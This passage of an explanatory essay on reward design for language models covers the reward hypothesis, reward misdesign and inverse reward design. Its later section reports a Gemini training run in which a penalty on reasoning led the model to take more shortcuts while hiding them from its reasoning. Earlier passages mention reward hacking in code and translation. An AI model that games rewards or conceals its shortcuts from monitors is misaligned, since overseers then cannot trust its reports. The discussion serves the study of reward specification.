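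Maximum likelihood is another defence, and it does not need a constraint rule. If the developer assumes the exponential form, the weights that make the human texts most probable also make the model's averages match those of the texts. Uffink's objection then becomes the problem of estimating weights from a limited sample, and a bad estimate can show up as poor predictions of unseen texts.

The assumption about the form of the model remains, and Porta Mana shows that it is a strong one. If the averages of the chosen features contain everything relevant in the data, then learning the average of any other feature of the same texts must not change the model's predictions. He prefers a derivation that can take in new averages, but it produces the maximum-entropy answer only with a particular kind of prior, and he concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all".

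Caticha also points out that the data do not determine which averages to use as constraints. Anyone who knows the length of every text can calculate the average length, but also the average squared or cubed length. He defends the method only when there is a separate reason to think a feature is relevant. The maximum-likelihood defence therefore makes the use of averages less arbitrary, but makes the choice of features more important.

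### Rewards that aim beyond the data

Rewards need not have any connection to the training data. Hoang and colleagues counted this against them, but it is often the reason for using one. In the experiments on proofs, the base model was wrong in almost half of its single attempts. Matching some collection of proofs would not justify that error rate, and a developer rewards correct proofs to reduce it. Similarly, when Jelassi and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests, the model solved more problems but became much worse at predicting the reference solutions, which may not matter to someone who only needs working code.

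But the same freedom can produce unwanted text. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, models rewarded for passing tests sometimes called functions they had never defined, or mixed explanations into the code so that it could not run. Models rewarded for BLEU sometimes began a translation well, then drifted into a list of labels such as "Português" and "Spanish" and stopped in the middle of a word.

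In these examples, the developers wanted more correct programs than the data contained, but they did not want to change how a translation ends. One way to make the first kind of change without the second is to choose the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet a requirement, because it changes only what the requirement makes necessary. A person can set the requirement without support from the data, and everything else stays as the base model learned it from the data. The objection by Hoang and colleagues therefore applies to training on a reward alone, and much less to a reward combined with a strong tie to the base model.

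That tie may also limit how far a model can improve. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that rewards for correctness amplify what the base model can already do and do not create fundamentally new abilities. They had each of their models write 16 solutions to one test problem, and the base model already gave all of these solutions a high probability. One problem is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Making a rare success common can also matter as much as a new ability, because a model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who tries once.

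### From what writers do to what they should do

Counting omissions in more restaurant descriptions would make the 22% figure more precise, but it could not show that a generator should omit facts at that rate. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Using the figure as a target assumes that the generator should write as those workers did.

Matching the data's rate is reasonable for many features. Whether a phrase sounds natural in English depends on how English speakers write, so their habits are the best evidence of what is correct. Someone simulating survey answers wants the same frequencies as in the survey. But whether a dish contains nuts does not depend on how many writers say so. The same dataset can be a good guide to word order and a bad one to accuracy, so the developer has to decide which features should match it. Choosing to match a feature means deciding that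 it matters and accepting the data's rate as a goal.

Asking people which texts are better comes closer to what they value, but combining their answers requires a voting rule. When a developer sets a target by hand, such as making half of all biographies about women, it is at least clear that someone made a decision. The decision can be harder to notice when the target is measured in data, because choosing to copy the data looks like a measurement. Kruszewski and colleagues recommend that developers publish their target distributions so that others can hold them to account. Developers who take their targets from data should do the same, and explain why the data are worth copying.

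The table lists the main choices that each approach leaves to people, with evidence that could correct them.

| Approach | Choice left to people | Evidence that could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Features | Faults that readers notice but the reward does not measure |
| Hand-written reward | Formula and weights | High-scoring texts that the developer or readers judge to be worse |
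| Hand-written reward | Strength of the KL penalty | Loss of fluency or variety, or too little improvement |
| Hand-set target | Target value | Harm that continues at the target rate, or large losses elsewhere in reaching it |
| Matching data | Features | Better predictions of unseen human texts when a feature is added |
| Matching data | Dataset | Checks of the texts against the facts, for errors; none for whether to copy the writers' habits |
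| Matching data | Base model and measure of distance | Human rates for combinations of features, and predictions of unseen texts |
| Matching data | Rule for turning a sample into targets | Averages in a new, larger sample |
| Hard rule or filter | The rule and its checker | Bad texts that pass and good texts that fail |
| Hard rule or filter | Measure of distance used in training | Success rates at the number of attempts users will make |
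| Learning from comparisons | People and texts to compare | Different results with other people or other texts |
| Learning from comparisons | Way of combining people's answers | Cases where the result harms a minority badly; none for how much that should count |

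## What this shows about specifying goals in reinforcement learning

Hoang and colleagues objected to combining several aims into one number, but much of reinforcement learning rests on the idea that one number is enough. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this idea in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. If he was right, some reward captures exactly what a developer wants from a text generator, though the developer may have no way of finding it.

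### When a single number exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes and between gambles over outcomes. For a text generator, an outcome is a finished text, and a gamble is a policy that writes different texts with different probabilities. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

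- Completeness: given any two gambles, the developer either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a developer who prefers A to B still does so if both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

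Each text can be given a number such that the developer always prefers the policy with the higher average if and only if the developer's preferences satisfy all four conditions.

Some reasonable-sounding goals break these rules. A developer may be unable to say whether a loss of accuracy is worse than a loss of privacy, yet not think the two are equally bad. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes such goals, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent should do. Someone who would not accept any risk of a false statement about nuts, however small, for any gain in style violates continuity. But that axiom is easier to accept than it first seems, because people often take small risks of serious harm for modest benefits, such as when they drive to a restaurant.

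Independence excludes goals about rates. Suppose a developer wants half of all biographies to be about women, and thinks a generator that writes only about women is as bad as one that writes only about men. If half of each generator's output is then replaced with biographies of women, the first generator still writes only about women, while the second meets the target exactly. Independence requires the developer to rate the two as equally good, but the developer prefers the second. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on another, as in *Safe RLHF*, can violate both independence and continuity.

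Under these four axioms, a whole text can be given a number. Reinforcement learning often adds up rewards for separate steps, where each reward depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which says that putting the same step before two outcomes must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

A goal that penalizes both omissions and repetitions breaks this axiom. A description that states the price is better than one that leaves it out. If we add a sentence stating the price to the start of both, the first description repeats the price and the second is complete, so the second is better. Multiplying the difference between them by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse their order. A reward that scores each sentence separately therefore can't discourage both errors, because if stating the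 price earns points the first time, it also earns points the second time. The developer can avoid this by scoring the finished text or by letting the reward depend on everything written so far.

### Why existence does not settle the weights

Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns preferences into a reward. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, then, for each outcome in between, finds the gamble between the best and the worst that is equally good.

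If a flawless description is the best outcome, one with an omission the worst, and one with a repetition in between, the developer can compare the description with a repetition to gambles between the other two. If they are indifferent when the gamble has a two-thirds chance of producing the flawless description, an omission is three times as bad as a repetition, so w = 3. If they are indifferent at three quarters, w = 4.

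Both answers satisfy the axioms, which require only that a developer's answers be consistent. The resulting reward is unique apart from its scale, but only because the developer has already settled every trade-off. An instruction to avoid omissions, additions and repetitions settles very few of them. The reward hypothesis is therefore compatible with the premise that the task does not determine a single formula.

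A suitable reward is trivial to write down when the goal is to follow a rule that fixes one action for every situation. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the reward can be 1 for each action that follows the rule and −1 for any other. But a developer who could write down that rule would not need reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a claim about intelligence rather than goals. They suggested that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence could all arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. Whether intelligence emerges might therefore depend little on which reward the agent receives. They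 also wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that methods designed for special cases, such as learning with several objectives, usually do not generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single numerical reward is itself the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They argued that agents should learn from the whole list of rewards.

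One reason is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, as it did with text B in the earlier restaurant example. This objection doesn't apply to every way of combining scores into a single number, since multiplying the two scores ranked B first.

No single number can rank every possible policy by a strict order of priority, such as "first avoid falsehoods, and only then improve the style", because such an order violates continuity. But the developer may only need the right policy to rank first. If the generator can write only a limited number of texts, a large enough penalty for falsehoods achieves that.

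The best argument from Vamplew and colleagues is that a suitable reward may exist but be impossible to design in practice. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if almost any reward can produce intelligence, the choice of reward determines what the agent uses its intelligence for. Because people disagree about ethics and change their minds, Vamplew and colleagues do not expect anyone to specify the right reward on the first attempt.

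One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent learns good policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and revise the choice. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, for example, the system might have no experience of weighing an animal's safety against production. It could recognise this and ask a responsible person or shut down.

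The overseer still has to choose a trade-off, but can do so after seeing the results of each option, and need not be the engineer who built the system. The model by Gupta and colleagues that takes weights in its prompt allows a similar choice. However, learning many policies takes more computation than learning one. An overseer who can compare only a few results may also still choose badly.

### Goals that need a changing reward

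*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that depend on how often an agent does things. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent moves between states by taking actions, and its policy determines how often it takes each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies these frequencies by fixed rewards and maximises the sum. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the frequencies, such as the squared distance between its frequencies and an expert's.

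Zahavy and colleagues proved that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same best policies. Every fixed reward has at least one best policy that never makes a random choice, for the same reason that a weighted sum leads to extremes. But some goals, such as spreading the frequencies as evenly as possible, can only be met by a policy that makes random choices.

Matching a distribution generally has this problem too, as with the earlier target of a 10% omission rate. If people never omitted anything, a fixed penalty would be enough.

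The KL penalty, which avoided this limit in the earlier examples, is itself a convex function of the policy's probabilities.

Zahavy and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can still reach convex goals if the reward keeps changing. They set up a game in which one player finds the best policy for the current reward, and the other sets the next reward based on the average of all the policies so far. To bring omissions to 10% by minimising the squared gap, the second player makes the penalty for an omission equal to 2 × (average omission rate − 0.1). Starting from a generator that omits a fact 40% of the time, the game goes like this:

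| Round | Penalty for an omission | Omission rate of the new policy | Average rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0% | 10% |

A program that picks one of the four policies at random for each description has an omission rate of 10%, although none of the policies has that rate on its own. If the average omission rate later fell below 10%, the penalty would become a bonus. Moment matching training uses the same penalty formula, but adjusts a single generator in small steps instead of finding a new best policy each time.

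Developers can also keep the reward fixed and change what they apply it to. If a generator writes ten biographies as one output, a reward of 1 when exactly five are about women makes an even split optimal. The model then gets one score for all ten biographies, which provides less information about each.

### How people choose rewards in practice

Some of the best evidence on how people design rewards comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple checks to rewards from published research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

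A designer can check a reward's weights by converting them into a trade-off that anyone can judge. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points if it crashes, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car averages more than a kilometre between crashes. No passenger would accept that crash rate, even though a 1,000-point penalty looks severe. An editor could check a text generator's reward in the same way, by working out how many repetitions carry the same penalty as one missing allergy warning.

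All eight research groups that described their design process tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully specified its problem, so outsiders can't easily work out what trade-offs the others implied. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that research on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design, including how to combine conflicting objectives.

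In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward designed by trial and error can fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely, and so work less well with others. The experts they observed designing rewards typically judged each action by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. The program that rode a bicycle in circles exploited a similar mistake, since each move towards the goal deserved a reward but the total it earned by circling was undeserved.

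Newer work offers designers ways to test a reward before relying on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of patterns of behaviour agrees with a person's ranking. A developer could use it to check how closely a reward's ranking of several sets of descriptions matches an editor's. The measure is unreliable if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they want. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from tuning rewards to learning them.

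*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives a reason for one of its weights. It trains language models to search for information with the formula

reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. The weight of 0.25 ensures that a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. It does not protect closer comparisons. An answer that scores 0.5 with no retrieval progress gets 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 with full progress gets 0.55.

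The researchers also tried several weights on 3,840 saved outputs before training and measured how often the retrieval bonus reversed the order of two answers. This test takes little compute and can rule out weights that are too large. But any weight below 1 would have kept a perfect answer ahead of a completely wrong one, so that requirement alone does not explain the choice of 0.25.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

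Rewards that designers choose by trial and error are reliable mainly in the situations they tried. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. Its method infers the intended reward from the one the designer wrote and the setting they wrote it for, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour.

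The method assumes that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by their own true standards (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). The agent starts with a range of possible true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that fit the designer's choice.

The three restaurant texts from earlier show that different weights can lead to the same text. Suppose a developer penalises each omission by two points and each repetition by one. The generator chooses C, which has three repetitions and no omissions, and the developer is satisfied. Any omission weight above 1.5 would also have led to C. The developer's satisfaction is evidence that the true weight is above 1.5, but it does not show whether the weight is 2 or 20.

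The difference matters when the generator has to choose, for a new restaurant, between a text with one omission and a text with five repetitions. The text with the omission is better if the weight is 2, but worse if it is 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend cautious behaviour in such situations. One cautious rule is to choose the text whose worst possible penalty is smallest. If the true weight could be anywhere from 1.5 to 20, the penalty for the omission could be as high as 20 points, while the penalty for five repetitions is always 5, so under this rule the generator chooses the text with the repetitions.

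Yet this result depends on a convention, namely which penalty we fix at one point. If we fix the penalty for an omission instead, the text with the omission always loses 1 point, and the text with five repetitions loses between 0.25 and 3.3. The same rule now selects the text with the omission, although the possible exchange rates between omissions and repetitions have not changed. Inverse reward design can show that the stated weight is uncertain, but someone still has to decide how to compare the possibilities.

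Asking the designer may be better than guessing. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks test situations likely to expose a bad reward, so that the designer can correct it. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving rewards than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful test was a road with only two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. For the text generator, a useful question would be whether one omission is worse than five repetitions, because different plausible weights give different answers.

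### A penalty that hid the behaviour

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

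| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of cheating in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the beginning. Anyone who looked only at its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention cheating less, although the evidence comes from only one small experiment.

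A heavier penalty would probably have made matters worse. The developers wanted to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty also discouraged mentioning them, and the model could avoid that part of the penalty by leaving them out of its output.

### Wrong weights, wrong features and the wrong form of goal

When a generator writes something bad, the developer can compare the reward for that text with the reward for a text they would have preferred. If the preferred text scores higher, the reward is correct for this pair and the training may be at fault. If it scores lower, the developer needs to find out what is wrong with the reward.

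| Problem | How to recognise it | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Different weights on the same features would put the preferred text first | Set new weights, or fit them to people's comparisons |
| Wrong features | The reward records the same features for a good text and a bad one | Measure whatever makes the difference |
| Wrong form of goal | The features are right, but no weights make the desired result the only best one | Use a different formula, or set targets for averages |

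Wrong weights are the easiest of these flaws to correct. The reward for the self-driving car that could crash every kilometre had the right features, distance and crashes, so a larger crash penalty would fix the trade-off. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, flawed features made larger agents do worse more often than wrong weights did.

The Gemini run shows why changing the weights can't make up for a missing feature. If the penalty depends only on what the reasoning mentions, a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention receives the same penalty as an honest solution, whatever the weight. The developer has to find a way to detect the shortcut in the solution itself.

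The wrong form of goal can be harder to notice, because each text may be acceptable on its own. If a generator writes good biographies but only about women, the fault appears only when someone counts how many are about women. The developer then needs a target for the share of biographies about women, not a different score for each biography.

Feature matching can help set the weights, because it fits them to data, and can help with the form of the goal, because it aims for averages. It does not protect against choosing the wrong features. If Google had trained the model to mention shortcuts as rarely as human programmers do, the model could have met that target by cheating without saying so.
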